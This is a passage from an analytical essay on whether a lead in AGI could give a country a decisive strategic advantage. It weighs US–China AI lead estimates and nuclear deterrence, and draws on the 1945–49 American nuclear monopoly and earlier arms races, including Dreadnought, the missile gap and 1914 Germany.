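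I find Ding's argument more convincing for the next few years than for a world with AGI. New technologies spread slowly partly because people have to learn new skills and reorganise their work. AGI could do some of this learning and reorganising itself, and the country with the best AI might then be the fastest to deploy it, though deployment would still require permission, factories and electricity.

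### How far ahead the United States is

The United States leads China in AI models by months, according to recent estimates. Anthropic estimated the lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, and The Cipher Brief estimated two to three months the same year. In September, the research group Epoch AI also estimated a lead of months. These estimates describe how long China would need to match American models. They are less informative about systems that companies use internally before release, and they don't cover how widely each country uses its AI.

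Computing capacity is harder to compare. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million graphics processors dedicated to AI. Their estimate covers only the United States, but the shortage of computing power that Chan describes suggests that China has less. Chan also reports that China is aggressively trying to become self-sufficient in semiconductors, which could narrow the gap if it succeeds.

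The Cipher Brief also reported that the American lead in models was once more than a year. If the lead was that large after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, China closed at least three-quarters of the gap in less than four years. At the fastest rate of catching up in Sytsma's simulations, closing three-quarters of the gap would take about 4.6 years. One opinion piece is weak evidence for a trend, but it suggests that China may be catching up faster than in any of Sytsma's simulations.

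AI has only recently begun to do much of the research that improves it. If progress comes to depend on how many AI systems a country can run to do this research, the American advantage in chips could widen the gap between American and Chinese models again. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that changes to American export controls could affect how hard it is for China to catch up, and that China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks this would be. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

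### Wealth and nuclear weapons

A country would have to turn even a growing AI lead into military power to gain a decisive strategic advantage. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A government would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. CNAS expects AGI to affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and wider political effects. A country could gain or lose power through some of these.

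The hardest task against a nuclear power would be removing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a first strike. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described this capability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon uses North Korea to show how little greater wealth matters against a nuclear power. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like this would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined major power. Now it deters invasion by itself, and the United States, despite its superiority, has failed to make it give up its weapons. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so a hundredfold gap in income is not enough to dominate a nuclear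 power.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

### What a disarming strike would require

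To overcome nuclear deterrence, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the other country's nuclear weapons, prevent the launch of any that survived, or intercept them in flight. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make this possible through better sensors that find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones that secretly sabotage weapons, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors.

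**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find, and an attacker would have to destroy all of them at about the same time. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that a submarine designed to stay hidden for decades could be obsolete when it enters service. Fearon mentions that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large inland lakes, beyond the reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea.

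An attacker would have to track road-mobile missiles, aircraft that may already be in the air, and warheads buried underground. Defenders can add decoys to make the search harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist, whose 2023 book on AI and nuclear war argues that combining so much sensor data may be impossible for any computer. That would be a very strong conclusion, because a problem with no general solution can still be solvable in the particular case an attacker faces, especially if the defender makes mistakes.

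**Command systems.** A cyberattack might prevent a government from ordering a launch. Fearon and Delaney both answer that states can disconnect their command systems from outside networks. Some messages must still travel by radio, and AI systems have recently found weaknesses in encryption now in use. Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes, which an attacker could not work out by mathematics alone. The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, though other problems might then matter more than nuclear weapons.

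**Missile defence.** A defence would have to stop any weapons that survived a first strike. Fearon argues that an adversary could overwhelm it with decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. An adversary could also avoid it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports, and each of these would require a quite different defence. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

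A simple calculation shows how demanding these tasks are. Suppose a country has 200 separate targets, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and the attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each target were 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 82%. If the attacker instead kept the 99% chance and added a defence that stopped 90% of the surviving weapons, it would have the same 82% chance that none got through. But that assumes each surviving target launches only one weapon, and a single missile submarine can launch many.

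Almost every part of an attack would have to work the first time, because the defender needs only a few working weapons. Failures would probably not be independent. One wrong assumption about how submarines hide could allow all of them to survive. Fearon's strongest argument, in my view, is that an attacker could not discover such a mistake beforehand, because it can't test the whole operation against a real opponent.

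### Analyses that disagree

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) accepts that no nuclear power has been able to disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation, but argues that a large lead in AI could change this. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, argues that AI-assisted research could make the necessary weapons practical to design and build. By Pimpale's standard, a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return, so an attack that disarmed China but left Russia able to retaliate would not qualify.

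That standard leaves room for disagreement about how much damage is acceptable. Delaney thinks that even an attack using miniature drones to block missile launches would probably leave dozens of usable warheads. Few governments would accept losing dozens of cities. Most would presumably still refuse if they expected to lose one or two, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might accept that loss.

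The main dispute is over whether the defender could adapt quickly enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted online, argues that nuclear weapons would only give a state that is behind in AI time to make its forces harder to destroy, and that without AI comparable to the leader's, the state would do this too slowly and eventually lose its independence. During the Cold War, deterrence survived intercontinental missiles and missiles with several warheads, but both superpowers had the technology to respond. Fearon replies, in effect, that a state doesn't need AGI for most of the available countermeasures. Decoys, smuggling and keeping bombers in the air all work with existing technology.

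The attacker would also need time. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who may disagree. According to Sytsma's report, a semiconductor factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. A network of ocean sensors and a shield of thousands of interceptors would probably take years too, and rivals would see at least the interceptors being built. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might shorten these times considerably, but the leader would have to build those factories first.

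I think Fearon has the better argument for a lead of a few months, or even two years, because the laggard could adapt with cheap methods while the leader was still building. His argument is weaker if the leader stays far ahead for a decade and its factories speed up along with its research. A decisive advantage over other nuclear powers therefore seems to require the kind of self-reinforcing lead Sytsma describes, and would also require the laggard to fail to copy or steal the technology for most of that decade.

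### What a lead would be worth if deterrence survived

A leader that couldn't disarm its nuclear rivals could still gain a lot. Fearon expects AGI to help armed forces take or hold territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital, and to be more useful against countries without nuclear weapons. If China got it first, for example, better targeting could help it disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Widespread hacking might also make governments less willing to start complicated operations, since they couldn't be sure their own systems would work.

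Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even "wonder weapons" would not remove the limits on a powerful state's ability to turn military strength into political results. It considers AI that could carry out a disarming cyberattack, locate every nuclear weapon, or out-think human commanders.

If governments believed their nuclear weapons would still protect them, they would expect losing the race to reduce their wealth and influence but probably not to end their independence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to lower enmity, which allows the leader to take more care over safety.

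Partial progress towards a disarming strike could be more dangerous than either success or failure. A leader that reduced the expected number of surviving warheads from hundreds to dozens would still be deterred in normal times, but its rivals would want to restore their ability to retaliate. Fearon mentions some alarming ways to do this, such as hiding nuclear devices in foreign cities or programming missiles so that nobody can contact them after launch. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike first.

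## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union wanted the bomb too, but they neither attacked the Soviet Union nor explicitly threatened to. Either they had a decisive strategic advantage and chose not to use it, or they never had one.

### How strong the monopoly was

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* shows that the United States had very few bombs for most of this period. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

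| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Weapons, Gartner | Total yield in megatons, Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The official figures probably deserve more weight, but both series show a small stockpile that began to grow quickly in 1948. Even the 1949 stockpile had less than half the explosive power of the first American hydrogen bomb test in 1952.

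The United States could not have used all of these weapons at short notice. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. It had created Strategic Air Command the year before to run its long-range bombers, but according to Jacob Battle, the force struggled to adapt to peacetime. By June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test, more than 260 American aircraft could deliver atomic bombs to Soviet targets.

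### What the planners expected

American planners thought of the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the bombing they had used against Germany and Japan. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this idea through a series of war plans. Pincher, drafted in 1946, called for immediate air attacks from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised to invade the Soviet Union. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary. Broiler, approved in November 1947, kept the early atomic attack but assumed much smaller forces. In Crankshaft, which followed in 1948, the planners considered killing civilians to break Soviet morale, but decided they didn't understand well enough whether this would work.

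In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic offensive would achieve. A committee of two officers from each service studied the current plan, Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), the committee predicted that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, kill up to 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. It did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control of its people, and it thought most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight.

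The Soviet army could also still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though it would gradually weaken as it ran out of fuel. The Soviet Union had just survived a war in which about 27 million of its people died, so the prediction that it would keep fighting seems reasonable.

These estimates were optimistic because the committee assumed every bomb would reach its target and left the likelihood of that to a separate study. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions but called those about morale informed opinion. Harmon and his colleagues still thought the bomb was the only way to do serious damage quickly, and that using it early in a war would bring very large advantages.

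The next war plan, Offtackle, reflected their pessimism. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the planners expected to lose most of Western Europe. The United States and its allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, continue bombing, and later return to the continent in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan in December 1949, when the United States had about 170 bombs. Holloway concludes from limited evidence that Soviet planners in 1950 expected much the same kind of war. Neither side thought atomic bombs alone would win it.

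### The Baruch Plan

The United States first tried to use its lead to negotiate international control of atomic energy. It presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control dangerous atomic activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

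The Baruch Plan built on an earlier proposal by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to American Scientist, Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it because he wanted someone conservative senators would trust, and Baruch's changes made the plan easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the revised plan a "veiled monopoly" for the United States.

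Both governments faced a commitment problem. The American plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could be sure the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret.

Stalin might have rejected any version of Baruch's plan. Holloway reports that he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as partly a move against the Soviet Union, so the American show of strength gave him a reason to catch up quickly. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how strongly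 Stalin would react.

### Pressure without an ultimatum

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack, but he did use the bomb as a signal. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked ground traffic into western Berlin, and the United States and Britain began supplying the city by air. In July, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to suggest that he would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Holloway notes that these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, because the Air Force had not modified them. Two months later Truman endorsed NSC 30, a policy paper which said that the United States must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war.

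Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, and officials under Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, came to believe that this mixture of resolve and restraint had worked. The bombers' contribution is difficult to judge because the airlift had already shown that the blockade was failing. The American monopoly also hadn't stopped Stalin from starting the blockade, or from supporting a Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

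Holloway argues that Stalin feared the bomb but thought that showing fear would invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". American officials had hoped that the Soviet side would be more flexible at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, but found it more stubborn. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. A leader in AI that hoped to get concessions just by being ahead might also find its rivals more stubborn.

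### Who wanted a preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, or at least many of them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, often lectured that the only real defence against atomic attack was to destroy the enemy's ability to launch one. A wartime bombing survey that he largely wrote had argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building forces intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, almost any preventive attack would count as self-defence. Gentile also quotes Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who strongly supported a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons.

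*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a Pentagon study from the Office of Net Assessment, lists other advocates, including Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, the mathematician John von Neumann and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. Winston Churchill supported the idea while he was out of office. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, which reviews the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, adds the physicist Leo Szilard. Few of these people called for war in public.

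Bertrand Russell did speak publicly about war with the Soviet Union, and scholars still disagree about what he meant. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell supported threatening war unless the Soviet Union accepted international controls, but did not support immediate war. In December 1947, for example, Russell proposed a powerful alliance that would tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and he was inclined to think it would join.

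Russell became less hopeful in 1948. In March he offered no opinion on whether the Soviet Union would give in, and in May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he did not think "the Russians will yield without war". David Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell intended the threat to prevent a war and would have preferred a negotiated agreement.

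Perkins and Blitz disagree mainly about whether to call this "preventive war". Both accept that Russell wanted to make the threat, and in a 1959 interview he said he had been prepared to carry it out. The difference between threatening a war and advocating one matters if the rival is likely to back down, but by May 1948 Russell no longer expected the Soviet Union to do so. The Office of Net Assessment study points out that his reasoning had depended on the Soviet Union being unable to retaliate, so his later opposition to American nuclear policy need not conflict with it.

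### How far the idea reached the government

A form of the idea reached the White House. In December 1947 a board evaluating American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported that offensive action would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It recommended that the United States be ready to act before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this recommendation and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal referred to legislation that would redefine aggression and require the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

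The board's proposal was closer to pre-emption than to preventive war, although Gentile treats it as the latter. The board wanted to stop an attack that an enemy was preparing, not to preserve the American monopoly. But if preparing an attack included building a bomb, as Anderson's reasoning implied, the two policies would be almost the same.

The military plans are also weaker evidence that the United States intended to start a war than some writers suggest. Perkins, citing another book, says that Broiler and Trojan featured attacks out of the blue. But Harmon and colleagues describe Trojan, which called for bombing 70 cities, as a plan for a war forced on the United States by aggression from the Soviet Union or its allies.

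Truman rejected preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was looking back on the late 1940s using ideas about deterrence that became established only after 1950. Still, Truman never adopted the board's proposal, which is consistent with what he wrote.

The most public calls for war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that people were still thinking about preventive war after Truman had silenced official discussion of it. The commitment problem gives one reason for this timing, since the United States was still far ahead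 in 1950 but everyone could now see that its lead would shrink.

### NSC 68

After the Soviet test, Truman asked for a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of the resulting paper, NSC 68, from February to April 1950, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*. Nitze's team rejected preventive war. They judged that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take control of most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

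Officials who rejected war could still favor coercion. In *Making Grand Strategy* (1999), which draws on his earlier study "A 'Wasting Asset'", the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that NSC 68 was much more aggressive than most people remember. Nitze and his colleagues wanted a military lead so large that the United States could push back Soviet power without fighting, through a "policy of calculated and gradual coercion". Nitze was willing to accept a higher risk of general war to achieve this.

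The government never carried out this part of the strategy. Rearmament began in earnest in late 1950, after the Korean War had started, and took two years to change the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy, and by the end of 1954 the United States had settled for defending the existing division of Europe. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) traces the question of attacking first to 1955.

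### Why the United States held back

**Too few bombs.** In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs, too few to carry out even a fifth of the attack that Harmon's committee later judged inadequate. The Office of Net Assessment study objects that Truman could have built more if he had wanted to exploit the monopoly. That is fair for 1945 to 1947, when bomb production had low priority. It suggests that the shortage resulted partly from not wanting a war and so cannot fully explain why there wasn't one.

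**Soviet strength in Europe.** The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but it could have answered an American attack by occupying Western Europe. This gave it a way to deter the United States, because Western Europeans, whom the monopoly was supposed to protect, would have been the first to suffer. The study again objects that the West had chosen to disarm so quickly after 1945. But Truman faced the results of that choice in every later crisis, and he could not rebuild an army in a few weeks.

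**Moral and political limits.** The Office of Net Assessment study treats these limits as the most important explanation. Americans believed that whoever starts a war is in the wrong, and Pearl Harbor had strengthened that belief. Quester's book, as Blackwell summarises it, similarly argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The two works should not count as independent support, because Quester probably wrote both. The Pentagon removed the name of the study's author, but the author mentions having written about the subject elsewhere.

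This moral limit was fairly narrow. Most officials ruled out starting a war, but the United States had already destroyed two Japanese cities, and its officers were prepared to kill millions of Soviet civilians if the Soviet Union started one. A government like this might show restraint towards a peaceful rival but become extremely violent after a provocation, including one it had misunderstood.

In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his complaint that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Even the Joint Intelligence Committee, which estimated how a war with the Soviet Union would unfold, did not know the timing, scale or likely effectiveness of American atomic attacks. This secrecy helps explain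 why so little informed debate took place, and it may have led outsiders such as Russell to overestimate what the United States could do. It explains less about Truman's decisions, since he could get this information.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency had thought probable. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that American intelligence gave no warning at all. The historian Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson discusses in *Book Review Roundtable*, blames the way intelligence work was organised. Groves had run a highly centralised effort to track the German bomb project during the war, but the later effort to track the Soviet project was less centralised. Soviet spies, meanwhile, had learned a great deal about the American project.

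The mistaken belief that the Soviet bomb was not due until the mid-1950s made waiting look safer than it was. The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 170 in 1949, so even someone who wanted a war had a reason to delay. The Office of Net Assessment study argues that a threat ten years away should still have prompted serious thought, as the prospect of an Iranian bomb has done more recently. That is true, but someone could think seriously about an attack and still wait until it had a good chance of success.

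These explanations support each other. Officials who already disliked the idea of starting a war had little reason to demand more bombs, and the shortage then gave them a practical reason not to attack. They could also tell themselves that they had plenty of time.

### An unused advantage, or none

The best evidence that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage is that Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, Stalin privately feared American bombs while pretending not to. If he would have given in to an ultimatum, the United States might have kept its monopoly without fighting and then extended its control to the rest of the world.

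Japan's surrender was a poor guide to how the Soviet Union would respond to the bomb, however. When Japan surrendered, it had already lost its navy and most of its empire, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. Stalin had a victorious army in the middle of Europe and had responded to milder pressure by becoming more stubborn. His fear of the bomb also made him more determined to get one.

The secret military estimates are stronger evidence that the monopoly was not decisive. Officers from all three services concluded that even a perfectly executed attack would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs based their next war plan on that conclusion. The officers were writing for a very small group, so they had no reason to reassure the public. Their judgement could still have been wrong, since nobody had ever bombed a country on that scale.

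The United States seems to have had a large but non-decisive advantage, since the Offtackle planners expected it to win eventually, after a long war. Several more years without a Soviet bomb might have made that advantage decisive. By 1952 the United States had 841 weapons, almost five times as many as in 1949. If the Soviet Union had still had none, the United States could have repeated the attack on all 70 urban areas several times.

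Later events do not fully settle whether the United States held back because it was weak or because of moral restraint. It became much stronger after 1950 and still did not attack, which suggests that a shortage of bombs was not the only reason. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons against American allies. American leaders never had both a strong capacity to win and a rival that could do little in return, so their restraint was never tested under a decisive advantage.

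For the same reason, four years of restraint are weak evidence that a country with decisive AI would leave others alone. They are better evidence of how a country with a strong but unproven advantage would behave. Such a country may offer terms that protect its own position, use its lead as a signal, and put off harder decisions because it expects to have more time.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

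Some features of the monopoly are likely to recur. The United States misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, would catch up. The United States also needed bombers, bases and years of production to make use of its scientific breakthrough, which supports Fearon's argument that a brilliant weapon design is not yet a military advantage. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan suggests how China might see the deal Aschenbrenner would offer it.

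A lead in AI would also differ from the American nuclear monopoly in important ways. The Soviet Union could not deter the United States with nuclear weapons, as China and Russia can now, so a leader in AI would have more to fear from its rivals than Truman did. On the other hand, a lead in AI might widen because AI could help its developers build better AI, whereas having atomic bombs did not help American scientists design better ones.

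AI could also provide a different means of attack. Truman could have used his advantage only by starting a war and killing enormous numbers of people. The moral objection might be much weaker if AI could disarm a rival without bloodshed, as in Bostrom's example. It would be weaker still if officials could call the attack a cyber operation and deny that it was a war.

Finally, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader hurries when its rival gets close, and American behaviour fits this. The United States built bombs slowly while it thought its lead was safe. Five months after the first Soviet test, Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, and it tested a full-scale device less than three years later. But the earlier slow pace came largely from demobilisation and low priority, not from a decision to spend the time on safety.

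## Other cases of acting on a perceived first-mover advantage

The United States gained its nuclear monopoly by rushing to build the bomb because it mistakenly thought Germany was ahead. Governments that feared a rival's first-mover advantage, or hoped to use their own, have also built up stocks of missiles, bombed reactors and started a world war, often with a poor idea of how strong the rival was.

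### Races against an overestimated rival

American officials had good reason to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Nobel Prize winner Werner Heisenberg was working for the German government. Houghton reports a wartime belief that the German project was significantly ahead of the American one. But according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project grew until it took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

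The German scientists misjudged the race too. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten physicists whom the British were holding when the news of Hiroshima arrived. Until then, they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. By 1944 the United States had a very large lead over Germany, but it hurried because it thought it might be losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can use its lead to be careful, but the United States could not because it did not know it had one.

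The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. Manhattan Project scientists showed that such an ignition was improbable, but some of them kept worrying until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why nobody spent longer studying the question.

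That fear had already faded. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission to find out what the Germans had achieved, concluded that they had no bomb and would not get one in a reasonable time. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project. Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to do so for moral reasons. He had been unhappy for some time. In a passage quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he explained that he had stayed because the Germans might still have found a shortcut.

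Everyone else found other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still going on, although CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos knew Japan lacked the resources to build its own bomb. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat also recalled that many colleagues just wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Albert Einstein, who had warned Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

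The United States overestimated a rival again after 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues say he hoped the Americans would believe they were hopelessly behind and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Eisenhower doubted this estimate, partly because of U-2 spy plane photographs, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

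The gap favoured the United States, which had 40 of these missiles in 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. As in 1944, the programme continued after the fear that had justified it was gone. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles, so at least 960 entered service after the government had learned its mistake. It had already ordered some of those, but it could have cancelled many and didn't.

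Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the build-up happened because the United States thought it was behind and couldn't see the Soviet Union's true position. They suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. Sputnik makes this doubtful, because it was a public demonstration and Eisenhower responded by speeding up the American satellite, which he had not been treating as urgent. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues reconcile the two cases by classing the satellite gap as small and the missile gap as large. That is easy to do now, but American officials in 1957 had to guess the size of both gaps.

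### HMS Dreadnought

A leader can also start a race by improving its own weapons. In 1906 Britain had by far the largest battle fleet. That year it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships had four, and steam turbines that made it faster than any of them. It outclassed every existing battleship, which reduced the advantage of Britain's larger fleet. Germany had little hope of matching the old fleet, but it could now compete in a new class where Britain led by one ship. It laid down its first ships of the new type in 1907.

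Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, believed that other countries were about to build ships like *Dreadnought* anyway, and he was right. The US Congress had authorised two in 1905, and Japan had started work on one. If Britain had waited, it would have kept its advantage in old ships for another year or two and might then have begun the new race from behind. So *Dreadnought* probably affected when the race began more than whether it happened. A laboratory that releases a much better AI model because its competitors are close to the same result can make Fisher's argument, but it will usually be hard to tell whether it is correct.

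Fisher also suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, as Britain had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to take the Danish fleet. The king told him he must be mad, but German leaders worried about this kind of attack. They planned for a dangerous period in which their fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to resist it.

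In 1909 the British government feared that German shipyards were secretly speeding up construction. Parliament paid for eight large warships in a single programme, twice as many as ministers had first been willing to commit to. The feared German acceleration did not happen. By 1914 Britain had about three dreadnoughts for every two of Germany's, and the German government had been giving priority to its army for two years. Britain kept its lead, but it had to pay for that lead a second time, and it made an enemy of Germany, which had some reason to think it was encircled.

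### Germany's closing window in 1914

Germany's foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later said that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany would then be unable to match its enemies. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win.

Moltke was roughly right about Russian plans. Russia was about to adopt a programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by around 40% by 1917, and it was using French money to build railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so quicker Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. He was much less right about how strong Russia would become. In 1917 its army was disintegrating and its government fell twice. But the war caused much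 of that collapse, so we can't infer from it how strong a peaceful Russia would have been.

In July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that this could bring in Russia, and in August it declared war on Russia and France. Moltke accepted the war because he expected Germany to decline, but Germany lost, and the war did it more harm than Russian railways were likely to do.

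In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed the war on European governments' mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage, when machine guns, barbed wire and railways favoured defenders. Governments that believe attacking is easy are more afraid of a rival's growth, because they think the rival will soon be able to conquer them. They also expect a war now to be easier to win, and expect to gain more by mobilising first. On this view, leaders who had understood the defender's advantage would have seen that Germany could live safely beside a stronger Russia.

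Keir Lieber, another political scientist, disputed this using newer historical work in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007). He argued that German planners understood the power of the defence and expected a long, terrible war, and that German leaders chose it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991), Trachtenberg argued against the related idea that the rush to mobilise first dragged governments into a war they did not want. He found that political leaders knew what mobilisation would lead to and kept control of their decisions.

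Better information about weapons might have been enough to prevent the war if Van Evera is right, but not if Lieber is right that Germany was after more than safety. Both accounts are compatible with Moltke's fear of decline, since he could think Germany's chances were getting worse without thinking they were good. Calming a laggard in an AI race might therefore require changing its expectations about the future as well as its beliefs about what AI weapons can do.

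### Attacks on nuclear programmes

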